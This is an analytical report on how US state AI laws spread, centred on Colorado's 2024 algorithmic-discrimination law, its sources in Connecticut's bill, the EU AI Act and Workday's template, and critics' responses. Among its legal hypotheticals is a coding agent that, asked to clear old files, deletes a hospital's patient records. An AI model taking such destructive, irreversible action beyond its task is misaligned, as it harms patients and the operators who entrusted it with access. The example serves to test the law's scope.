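# How early state AI laws shape later ones: policy diffusion, discrimination and catastrophic risk

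## State AI laws and the study of how policies spread

State legislatures have written most of the US law that deals specifically with artificial intelligence. Colorado passed the first broad statute of this kind in May 2024. It would have required companies that build AI systems, or use them to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, to take care that the systems did not discriminate against protected groups. Legislators in other states took up similar bills. California, New York and Illinois passed laws about a different risk, that very powerful models might contribute to mass deaths or enormous damage. Meanwhile, Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

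If Colorado's early choice shaped the later ones, that would be an example of policy diffusion, in which some governments' earlier policy choices influence another's. Political scientists have studied policy diffusion since the 1960s, mostly by looking at laws on subjects like schools, welfare and smoking.

### Why states and not Congress

Congress has stalled on AI regulation while the states have gone ahead, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Presidents have acted by executive order, but a successor can revoke an order, as Donald Trump did in 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Efforts to restrain the states have also made little progress. Senate Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and then dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more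 than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to restrict some federal grants to states with AI laws. Six months later, ABC News reported no indication that the White House had taken a state to court or withheld money. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

States also had experience regulating new technology. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls them "regulators of first resort" for technology that Congress is slow to handle, and traces this role to privacy law. Since California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, at least nineteen states have adopted comprehensive privacy statutes. Most of these regulate automated decisions or profiling, often by requiring disclosure, impact assessments and a way to opt out when software helps decide on credit,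 housing, work or health care. The European Union's data protection regulation has a similar rule. Many states therefore had rules for important automated decisions about people before Colorado wrote its AI law, which matters for any claim about which state copied which.

The number of state AI laws has grown quickly. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of one enacted state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) found 260 AI measures in 47 states in the 2025 sessions, of which 22 had passed by late June. Trackers disagree about what counts as an AI bill, so these figures can't be combined into a single series. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports AI bills in nearly every state that held a session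 in 2026. It was written for a technology trade association that would prefer a single national approach.

State policies can also become national policy. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, collected 170 policies that began in the states and found that 81 later became national policy through Congress, the courts or an executive order. A model that used the wealth, politics and other traits of the early adopters correctly predicted whether a policy would become national about 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 52% from guessing "no" every time.

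### How a state bill becomes law

A legislator introduces a bill, and the chamber's leaders send it to a committee. The committee can hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the full chamber, or let it die, as happens to many bills. A bill that passes the first chamber repeats the process in the second (Nebraska has only one) and then goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto, but they usually need a large majority.

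State legislators have little time for this. Colorado's constitution caps the regular session at 120 calendar days, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2026), and in 2026 the legislature used all of them, from January 14 to May 13. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) shows New Mexico finishing in a month and Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota holding no regular session that year.

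Legislatures are also short of staff. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) sorts them into full-time, hybrid and part-time, with an average of 1,250, 469 and 160 staff respectively. The staff figures date from 2015, so they are only a rough guide. California, New York and Illinois have full-time legislatures. Colorado has a hybrid one, a group whose members spend about three-quarters of a full-time job on legislative work and earn about $41,000 a year. Few legislators in any state have technical training in AI, and Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees or task forces to study it. A legislator with a few aides and four months to pass a bill has good reason to start from another state's text, though this doesn't show that any legislator did so.

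Because governors can veto bills, a state's laws don't always show what its legislature cared about. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to avoid causing catastrophic harm, write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it while endorsing its aims. Someone who counted only statutes would conclude that California ignored catastrophic risk that year, even though its legislators had fought over it for months.

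### How researchers study the spread of laws

The political scientist Jack Walker founded the study of how policies spread among states with a 1969 article. According to Baumgartner (2006), in *The Diffusion of Innovations Among the American States*, Walker came to write it after supervising student interns in Michigan's capital in the 1960s and noticing that lawmakers often asked officials whether other states offered a precedent for a program under review. Scholars had been comparing changes in state spending, but Walker looked at when each state first adopted a policy, an approach that Boehmke and Skinner (2012) trace to research on how farm technology spread among farmers. The article scored every state's innovativeness across 88 programs, and richer states tended to score higher. Baumgartner notes that Walker was just as interested in the policies that failed to spread, which people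 who cite Walker often miss.

Berry and Berry (1990) name Virginia Gray's study as the next influential step. Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, took twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights and tracked the share of states that had each one. For many innovations that share follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. Gray modelled the curve as the result of contact between states that had the law and states that did not:

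$$A_t = A_{t-1} + b\,A_{t-1}(L - A_{t-1})$$

Here $A_t$ is the share of states with the law in year $t$, $L$ is the largest share that will ever adopt it, and $b$ measures how readily contact leads to a new adoption. For fair housing laws, Gray estimated $b$ at 0.32 and $L$ at 0.39. With these values, the contact term adds about 0.9 percentage points a year when a tenth of the states have the law, 1.2 points when a fifth have it, and almost nothing when the share is close to $L$.

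The formula fitted all twelve laws well, but a simpler version without the contact term fitted nearly as well, so the good fit alone is not strong evidence of influence. Adding the term made a statistically significant difference for six of the twelve laws, but for none of the three civil rights laws, which are the most similar of the twelve to a law on algorithmic discrimination.

A national political movement can lead many states to pass similar laws at about the same time without much copying one another. In one of Gray's cases, eighteen states adopted pensions for mothers with dependent children in 1913. In the previous election for governor, the Progressive Party had averaged 15.2% of the vote in those states, compared with 6.5% in the states that adopted the pensions later.

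Gray also doubted that some states are leaders in general. States that moved early on one civil rights law tended to move early on the others (an average rank correlation of 0.67), but for education laws the correlation was only 0.17. The formula also assumes that states keep the laws they adopt, so it cannot describe a repeal. Gilardi (2016) points out that researchers can also study how states abandon policies as a form of diffusion, and that diffusion is a process, distinct from the outcome of state laws becoming more similar.

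### Learning, emulation, competition and coercion

Later researchers studied why one government's choice affects another's. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four mechanisms and tests them on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

Learning means adopting, changing or rejecting a policy because of evidence about how it worked elsewhere. A child who avoids a hot burner after watching someone touch it has learned. Emulation means copying a policy because of who adopted it, whatever its results. Shipan and Volden call this imitation and compare it to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did.

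Competition means that a state responds to how a neighbor's policy affects its own economy or budget. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) explains that some states started lotteries because their residents were crossing the border to buy tickets. Competition can also stop a policy from spreading, if lawmakers fear that a strict rule will drive businesses away. Coercion means that another government, usually a higher one, forces the choice or penalizes refusal. The federal government got states to raise the drinking age by threatening to withhold highway money.

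Shipan and Volden found signs of all four in the smoking rules. Emulation faded fastest, and small cities were more prone to it than large ones. But their measures were indirect. They measured learning by how widely other cities in the same state had adopted a restriction, and emulation by whether the nearest larger city had one. They acknowledge that a smoking ban in a neighboring city can be a lesson, an economic worry and an example to copy all at once. They also note that nobody can learn from a policy that no one has yet tried, which makes it hard to argue that states learned from a law that never took effect.

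### Three claims that can fail separately

A law's regulatory framing consists of the harm it addresses, the event that triggers it and the parties it applies to. Colorado's 2024 law addressed algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment of a protected group or an unlawful differential impact on it. The trigger was a "consequential decision", one that significantly affects a person's access to things such as work, housing or credit. The law applied to both developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it on or for people. The laws on catastrophic risk define their scope by the model and apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Since a legislature can borrow one part of a framing and change the rest, the claim that Colorado's approach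 spread may be partly true.

The strong version of the story combines three claims that each need their own evidence: other states copied the discrimination framing, that framing became hard to abandon, and it drew attention away from catastrophic risk and harm by AI agents.

Dawson and colleagues identify 2025 bills in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland that closely followed Colorado's, which gives some initial support to the claim that states copy one another's AI laws. They also report that three of the four died in committee, so legislators there may not have wanted the text. It would count against copying if later bills named other harms, triggers and parties, if the wording they share with Colorado's law appeared in an older document that both drew on, such as a privacy statute, or if a wave of bills came from states that had similar politics but little contact with one another.

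The claim that the framing became hard to leave is a claim about lock-in, in which an early choice persists because changing it has become difficult, even if people would now prefer another. A common example is which side of the road a country drives on. When Sweden switched sides in 1967, it had to change its signs, its buses and everyone's habits. A state that dropped or replaced the framing quickly and easily would be evidence against lock-in. Colorado's repeal looks like such a case, except that the replacement law kept "consequential decision" as its trigger. But lawmakers may keep a definition simply because they still think it is right, so evidence for lock-in also has to show that changing the definition would be difficult.

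Displacement is the hardest of the three to establish. It means that one issue receives less legislative attention *because* another receives more, so showing that catastrophic risk receives little attention is not enough. Migineishvili and colleagues read 18 reports by state AI committees and found that 61% raised discrimination and toxicity, while 13% raised cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. In the research literature they used for comparison, the figures were 70% and 57%. The gap is much wider in the state reports, but California, New Mexico and Oklahoma published theirs in 2023 and Vermont in 2020, before Colorado passed its law, so that law cannot explain the limited attention those four committees gave to catastrophic risk.

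If bills on discrimination and catastrophic risk increased together in the same legislatures, that would count against the idea that the first crowded out the second. So would evidence that interest in catastrophic risk was just as low before 2024 as after. California's fight over SB 1047 came in the same year as Colorado's law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with frontier laws by October 2026. A separate test is needed for whether discrimination bills led legislators to neglect AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own, such as running code or using websites. If states that never took up a discrimination bill neglected agents just as much, the neglect must have some other cause. The simplest explanation would be that legislators drafted the early bills before agents were widely used.

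### Timeline

- **May 2024:** Colorado enacts SB 24-205, on discrimination in consequential decisions.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, on catastrophic risk.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **During 2025:** California and New York pass laws on frontier models.
- **December 11, 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
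- **2026:** Colorado repeals and replaces its 2024 law before it takes effect.
- **June 2026:** A draft federal bill proposes three years of preemption for state laws on AI development.
- **By October 2026:** Illinois enacts a frontier law with independent audits.
- **December 1, 2026:** A trade association reports AI bills in nearly every state with a 2026 session.

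## What Colorado's 2024 law regulated and what it left out

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the legislative session ended on May 8. The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that a Senate committee approved it 3–2 and the full Senate passed it 23–11. The House passed an amended version 41–22 on the last day of the session, and the Senate then passed that version 28–7. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17. Its duties were to take effect on February 1, 2026, but the legislature delayed them and then replaced the law.

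### Which systems the law covered

Most of the duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied only to "high-risk" AI systems. A company would have had to answer four questions to find out whether it had one under the bill's definitions.

1. Is there an AI system? The definition includes any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Almost all modern AI fits this, and some ordinary software may too.
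2. Is there a consequential decision? The decision must have a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets something, or on its cost or terms. It must also fall in one of eight fields: education, employment, finance, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.
3. Does the system make the decision, or is it a "substantial factor" in it? A factor is substantial if an AI system generated it, it helps in making the decision and it could change the outcome. The law can therefore apply even when a person makes the final choice.
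4. Does an exception apply? For example, the law exempts a system that only performs a "narrow procedural task", and some systems that check past human decisions for unusual patterns.

Legislators found the third question the hardest to settle, according to *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that helped convene a group of state legislators working on AI. Business groups feared that a broad test would cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools, while civil rights groups feared that companies could avoid a narrow one by having an employee rubber-stamp whatever the software recommended. The "substantial factor" test was meant as a compromise, but neither side liked it.

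The exceptions cover many everyday technologies, from calculators and spell-checkers to video games, as well as chatbots that answer questions under a use policy prohibiting discriminatory or harmful content. But the law exempts these technologies only when they neither make a consequential decision nor are a substantial factor in one, and technologies that meet this condition are not high-risk anyway. The list therefore seems to exempt nothing, though it may have reassured some businesses.

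Other exceptions depended on who was using the system. Insurers subject to Colorado's 2021 law on predictive models in insurance complied automatically, as did banks whose regulators imposed equivalent rules. Systems approved by a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration, were also exempt.

### What developers and deployers would have had to do

Both the developer and the deployer of a high-risk system had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Under this standard, familiar from negligence law, compliance depended on whether a company took sensible precautions, so a company whose system discriminated had not necessarily violated the law. Rice and colleagues contrast this with California's AB 2930, a 2024 bill whose earlier versions would have prohibited deployers from using tools that resulted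 in algorithmic discrimination.

The other duties specified what reasonable care involved. If a company complied with them, the law presumed it had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise.

A developer had to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, and an account of how it had tested for and tried to reduce discrimination. It also had to publish a statement about its high-risk systems. If the developer learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer.

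A deployer had more duties because it dealt with the people affected. It needed a risk management program, judged partly against published standards such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It also had to complete a written impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification to the system. The assessment covered the system's purpose, the data it used, whether it risked discriminating, and what the deployer had done about that risk.

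Before a consequential decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using AI. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to explain the main reasons and how much the system had contributed. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, and a human had to review the appeal where technically feasible. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general.

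Deployers with fewer than fifty employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public statement if they met other conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to notify people and hear appeals.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. People could not sue under it, though they kept their rights under other laws. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through its own testing, an internal review or user feedback, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

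### Three cases

Suppose a retailer with 500 employees buys software that scores job applicants, and a manager interviews the highest scorers. The software is an AI system used in hiring, one of the listed fields. The manager makes the final choice, but a low score can stop an applicant from getting an interview, so the score is a substantial factor. The vendor and the retailer both have duties. If the software gives older applicants lower scores for no good reason, the retailer should have looked for this in its impact assessment, and a rejected applicant can ask for a human to review the decision. To sue, the applicant would have to use existing employment law.

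If a general-purpose chatbot helped someone grow and spread a dangerous pathogen, the law's rules for high-risk systems would not have applied, because the chatbot was not being used to decide whether a Colorado resident got a job, a loan or anything else the law listed. Nor would mass deaths from the attack have counted as algorithmic discrimination. The law also required companies to tell consumers when they were interacting with any AI system, high-risk or not, unless this was obvious. The chatbot's company might have had to make that disclosure to the attacker.

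The same chatbot would be high-risk if an employer used it to rank applicants. Its developer might then have to give the employer a general statement of the system's known harmful uses, which could conceivably mention weapons. But the law did not require the developer to prevent its use for weapons.

In the third case, which is less clear, a hospital asks a coding agent to clear out old files, and it deletes patients' records. The agent met the law's definition of an AI system because its outputs can affect "virtual environments", and health care was one of the areas the law covered. But deleting a database is not, in any ordinary sense, a decision about whether to give a patient care. A lawyer could argue that it is, because doctors may have to delay treatment without the records. Even if a court agreed, the law's duty of care was about discrimination, and the agent deleted everyone's records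 alike. If the agent had been booking appointments and had given worse slots to patients who spoke little English, the law would plausibly have applied, because limited English proficiency was one of the traits it protected.

| | Résumé screener | Chatbot that helps plan an attack | Coding agent that deletes records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consequential decision? | Yes, on employment | No | Probably not |
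| Makes the decision or is a substantial factor? | Yes | Does not arise | Arises only if deletion counts as a decision |
| Could the harm be algorithmic discrimination? | Yes | No | Not if all patients are affected alike |
| Duties under the law | Care, assessment, notice, appeal, reports | Disclosure that it is AI, unless obvious | None aimed at the deletion |

The law could cover a chatbot or an agent, but only when the system affected a decision about a person in one of the eight fields. The law did not set stricter rules for more capable models. A simple scoring formula for loans could be high-risk, while the most powerful model in the world could fall outside that category if people used it only to write code.

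### Where the parts came from

Much of the wording in SB 24-205 came from earlier sources. Rice and colleagues trace its definition of AI to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, and the phrase about legal or "similarly significant" effects to the European Union's data protection regulation. Privacy laws in Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut had already used that phrase to let people opt out of profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things about someone. SB 24-205 also required deployers to tell people about their opt-out right under Colorado's existing privacy law, where it applied.

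Rules on hiring had already regulated software according to its role in a decision. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Rice and colleagues illustrate the worry about narrow tests with an investigation of 391 employers that found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. In 2023 a California bill, AB 331, used the stricter term "controlling factor", which also appeared in draft legislation from the HR software company Workday. "Substantial factor" first appeared in Connecticut's SB 2 in 2024, and Colorado took it from that bill.

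Civil rights groups contributed too. In December 2023 the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published a model bill whose definition of discrimination excludes testing one's own system for bias, widening an applicant pool to increase diversity, and the conduct of genuinely private clubs. Colorado's definition has the same three exceptions in very similar words.

Colorado's bill, SB 24-205, drew most directly on one from Connecticut. MultiState's *Colorado Governor Receives Landmark AI Bill* describes Rodriguez's bill as mirroring the language of SB 2, by the Connecticut senator James Maroney. The two senators had chaired a multistate working group on AI together, and according to TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), they wanted identical bills that other states or Congress could use as a framework. As SB 24-205 neared its final votes,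 Connecticut's governor threatened to veto SB 2. Rodriguez went ahead with his bill even though Colorado would have to go first alone and Polis's administration wanted a task force instead.

Colorado was the first state to enact this combination of rules, but it invented few of them, so a later bill with similar wording did not necessarily copy Colorado's law.

### What the EU regulated that Colorado did not

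The EU's AI Act is the other obvious model for Colorado's law. The European Parliament approved it on March 13, 2024, four weeks before Rodriguez introduced the Colorado bill. The Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, puts strict requirements on high-risk systems, and sets transparency rules for some others, such as chatbots and deepfake tools. It places few or no requirements on most AI. The law firm MSK (2024) told its clients that Colorado had taken a risk-based approach "just like" the EU's.

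The wording suggests more than a general resemblance. The Colorado General Assembly's introduced version of *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) had four exceptions to the high-risk category, for:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person had already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions; and
- preparing for an assessment.

The EU Act has the same four, in the same order and nearly the same words. Colorado's enacted law kept the first and third. The text may have reached Colorado through Connecticut, but it's hard to believe anyone wrote it independently of the EU Act.

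The bill as introduced also borrowed from the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into other products. From January 2026, developers of these models would have had to document how they trained and tested each model, share technical information with companies that built on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Other sections would have required machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio and video.

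Legislators removed all of this within a month. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), dated April 24, still defined general-purpose models. MultiState reports that in early May lawmakers removed the provisions on these models and on synthetic content. Rodriguez told the Senate on May 3 that the bill had started with a much broader range of technologies and that "at the core of this bill is high-risk discrimination."

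One change, however, broadened the definition of a high-risk system. Under the introduced bill, a system was high-risk only if someone had "specifically developed and marketed" it for consequential decisions, or modified it for that purpose. The April amendment based the definition on what the system does when deployed, and the final law kept that approach. As a result, a general-purpose model could become high-risk if a bank used it to assess loan applications.

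But even the introduced bill left out the EU Act's rules for the most dangerous models. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale, for example to public health or safety. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which California's SB 1047 copied. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The risks named in the Act's introductory text include models making it easier to develop biological weapons.

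A powerful enough chatbot that helped someone plan a biological attack would therefore raise questions under the EU Act but not under Colorado's law. The deleted hospital records would be a harder case even in Europe, because coding tools are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Much would depend on whether the agent ran on a model with systemic risk and what its developer had done to prevent such accidents.

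Europe's high-risk category is also wider in ways unrelated to advanced models. It covers safety components of critical infrastructure, many uses in policing and border control, and AI in products such as medical devices. Its requirements are meant to protect health and safety as well as fundamental rights. Colorado's drafters had included decisions in criminal cases, such as sentencing and parole, and access to utilities such as water and electricity, but both were removed before the final vote.

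When Colorado's legislators narrowed the bill to discrimination, they dropped its rules on general-purpose models. The bill had never contained a duty to prevent catastrophes, which matters for the claim that discrimination displaced catastrophic risk. The dropped rules would have made developers document more about their models, and regulators might later have built on that, but a developer could have complied without checking whether its model could help make a weapon.

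### Why the sponsors chose discrimination

Rodriguez called AI regulation "badly needed" and said the aim was to reduce algorithmic discrimination and make AI safer for consumers, according to MultiState. The simplest argument for starting with discrimination was that people thought it was already happening. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that consumer advocates pointed to discrimination in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance pricing. Rice and colleagues cite critics who thought laws on the largest models addressed speculative risks while neglecting documented ones, such as bias.

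Discrimination was also already covered by existing law, so legislators did not have to decide from scratch that a landlord shouldn't reject tenants because of their race, or which traits deserve protection. Rice and colleagues note that most state bills of this kind focus on areas such as employment, education and housing because civil rights law already covers them and because they matter so much to people's livelihoods. Colorado also had experience with predictive models from its 2021 insurance law.

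This approach also has a practical advantage, though that is an inference from the law's structure, not something its sponsors are on record as saying. When a bank refuses a loan, it knows who was affected. It can notify that person, explain the decision and reconsider it, and the attorney general can look at how the bank treated similar applicants. These tools would be of little use against a pandemic, because neither the developer nor the user would know the victims, and an appeal afterward would not help them.

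Legislators may still have thought safety important. *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a Future of Privacy Forum presentation for legislators, listed six reasons why states wanted to regulate AI, including preventing discrimination and making sure that AI in areas like critical infrastructure, health care and transportation was reliable and secure. But the most common approach it found in state bills was to regulate AI used in consequential decisions, which does little to make the AI in a power grid reliable or secure.

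### What critics said in 2024

Polis signed the bill "with reservations", which he explained in a letter to legislators quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). He objected that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", and he asked the legislature to reconsider this before the law took effect. He also warned of a "complex compliance regime", said that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation, and wanted Congress to set a national approach.

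The objection about intent was overstated. Federal employment law already restricts some practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group, an effect called disparate impact. Rice and colleagues explain that such an effect is not automatically illegal, and that further analysis has to show whether the practice is discriminatory. Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so the act seems to have relied on existing law to define discrimination and added a duty to look for it. Still, Rice and colleagues thought it unclear how provisions like this would interact with civil rights law, and Polis reasonably asked why AI needed a separate framework.

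Businesses complained mostly about breadth and speed. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis that the process had been "rushed" and that the definition of AI could cover all software. It also expected people to appeal any decision they disliked, since they would have no way of knowing whether an algorithm had discriminated against them. The law limited appeals to adverse decisions involving a high-risk system but required no evidence of discrimination, so the worry about the number of appeals was reasonable. A week after the signing, a joint industry letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), said that the "overwhelming majority" of the signatories' concerns remained unaddressed.

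Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of a Denver AI company that planned to offer large language models, wondered whether it should block banks from uploading loan applications and employers from uploading résumés, according to Colorado Newsline. He was concerned that the company could be liable if they misused a general-purpose tool. The final text gave such a company some protection, because a developer's duty of care covered only the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. But a company that sold a tool for almost any purpose would have had trouble saying which uses it had intended.

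Others thought the law was too weak. The attorney general's office testified that it feared the bill had too few guardrails, according to TSS Colorado. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that enforcement was "very weak" and that the exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets were too generous. He still thought the bill was about as good as could be hoped for, given that it grew out of a technology company's model legislation.

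## How bill text and definitions travel between states

Scherer was probably referring to Workday, an HR software company whose customers include more than half of the Fortune 500. In 2023 and 2024, its lobbyists promoted a model bill, a template for legislators in several states to adapt. Civil rights groups, conservatives and unions wrote their own templates, and a group of legislators from across the country met to compare ideas.

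### Workday's template

In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that central parts of six state bills closely resembled a confidential draft of Workday's model legislation. Legislators had introduced the bills since January in New York, Washington, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Illinois and California.

Some of Workday's contacts with lawmakers about these bills are on record. Chandler Morse, a Workday lobbyist, told Maryland lawmakers in October 2023 that the company was having "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. Another Workday lobbyist told Washington lawmakers that most of them were "not running for office thinking about AI as often as we do". Workday executives sent the draft to James Maroney, the Connecticut senator whose SB 2 became the basis for Colorado's bill, and Maroney said he considered their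 ideas. Clyde Shavers, a Washington representative, worked with Workday and other technology companies, and also spoke to a California legislator whose bill Workday had helped shape. Shavers wanted to avoid conflicting state rules that companies would struggle to follow.

But the states with lobbying and the states with matching bills are not exactly the same. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Rhode Island or Illinois, where The Record found matching bills. In Maryland, where Morse testified, nobody had introduced a matching bill.

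### The dispute over "controlling factor"

The most disputed line in the template limited the rules to tools built, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. The retailer whose software scores job applicants, and whose manager interviews the highest scorers, could argue that the manager controls the decision and so the law does not apply. Under Colorado's "substantial factor" test, the law would apply.

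Scherer told The Record that the line was "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Companies would decide for themselves whether their software was the controlling factor, and the template did not require independent audits that might contradict them. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, added that an employer claiming the exemption would not have to tell workers that it used such a tool.

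In its policy paper *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023), Workday had argued that software that replaces human decisions is riskier than software that informs them, because it can make far more decisions, far faster, and without human judgment. It said a person who uses a tool's advice remains accountable for the result. Workday also thought it too early to require outside audits, since there were no agreed technical standards for auditing AI and no binding professional standards for auditors. It preferred impact assessments, which companies already carried out under privacy laws.

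The point about audits has some force, as an audit without a standard may reassure people more than it should. The argument about human judgment is weaker for the kind of software Workday sells. If a recruiter reads only the top fifty of a thousand ranked applications, no person has judged the other 950. Workday also had a direct interest in the outcome, because Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was suing the company, alleging that its software had led to his rejection from more than 100 jobs. Workday said the suit had no merit.

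### California's three attempts

California's three bills show what happened to the clause over time. The first, *AB 331* (2023), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers and deployers of automated decision tools to assess them every year, and would have let people sue. It died in the Assembly's appropriations committee.

Bauer-Kahan tried again in February 2024 with AB 2930, which left out the right to sue. Workday endorsed the proposal after that right was removed, according to *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024). The company argued that lawsuits would leave the rules to judges who often lack technical expertise and produce inconsistent results. In Bauer-Kahan's press release for the bill, Morse said Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

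The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024), an analysis for an April 2024 hearing, lists Microsoft and Workday as supporters of the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce and many other trade associations as opponents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed the bill, because it thought a single set of standards could not suit so many kinds of decision. A coalition that included the service workers' union SEIU California offered to support the bill if Bauer-Kahan amended it, including to stop employers from escaping the law through rubber-stamping.

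Bauer-Kahan agreed to replace "controlling" throughout her bill with "substantial", the word that Connecticut's SB 2 and Colorado's bill used that spring. The three sponsors may have coordinated, since they belonged to the same circle of legislators, or each may have responded to similar complaints.

AB 2930 never became law. Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 1018, passed the Assembly in 2025 and dropped the "factor" test from its main definition. The California Legislature's digest describes an automated decision system as software "designed or used to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" that materially affects people. That wording is closer to New York City's 2021 hiring law than to Workday's template. The bill would require developers to evaluate how well their systems perform and share the results with deployers, who from 2027 would have to make disclosures to the people affected.

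### Templates from civil rights groups, conservatives and unions

*Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, summarizes the group's model bill, which is meant to prevent discrimination and other harms from algorithms, including the large language models behind chatbots. The bill also covers privacy, including what counts as consent to the use of personal data. Its text follows the format of a congressional bill, and it had the most success in Congress.

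The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings together businesses and state legislators, most of them conservative, to write model bills. ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* would create a state office to look for rules that hold AI back and for gaps in existing law. The office would run a "learning laboratory" where companies could test AI products under reduced penalties for a year, with one possible extension. The model act supports enforcing existing discrimination law whether or not someone uses AI, but it puts no duty on companies in general to prevent discrimination.

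ALEC later adopted more AI templates. Its *Communications and Technology* reports four in two years, including a "Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act". ALEC opposed laws like Colorado's, but it evidently felt that it needed a position on AI and discrimination.

Unions wanted much more than notices and impact assessments. The Communications Workers of America's guide, *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, recommends letting unions independently test employers' software, letting workers get a human review of any decision, and barring employers from using AI to identify union organizers. It also covers electronic monitoring, which most discrimination bills leave out. The guide points to templates from a committee affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and to one that the UC Berkeley Labor Center was developing.

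The guide also shows how hard it is to classify Colorado's law. It lists SB 24-205 as an example of pro-worker legislation, but later warns members about "the Workday bills", which legislators had introduced in at least eleven states, including Colorado. Bedayn and colleagues report that Colorado's AFL-CIO had been less ambivalent, opposing the bill because it relied on companies to report their own discrimination.

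### The legislators' working group

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group let legislators share bill text without going through a company or an advocacy group, though both could speak at its meetings. In a 2024 open letter published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, about sixty legislators from 32 states said they had been working together since 2022. By October 2024 it had over 200 members from more than 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which organized the group.

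Maroney chaired the steering committee. The Record reports that Maroney was the lead sponsor of Connecticut's data privacy law and that many other states copied it, partly because of Maroney's work with the same network. Maroney was now trying to spread AI legislation the same way. The committee also included Rodriguez of Colorado, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia, who all sponsored broad AI bills, with very different results.

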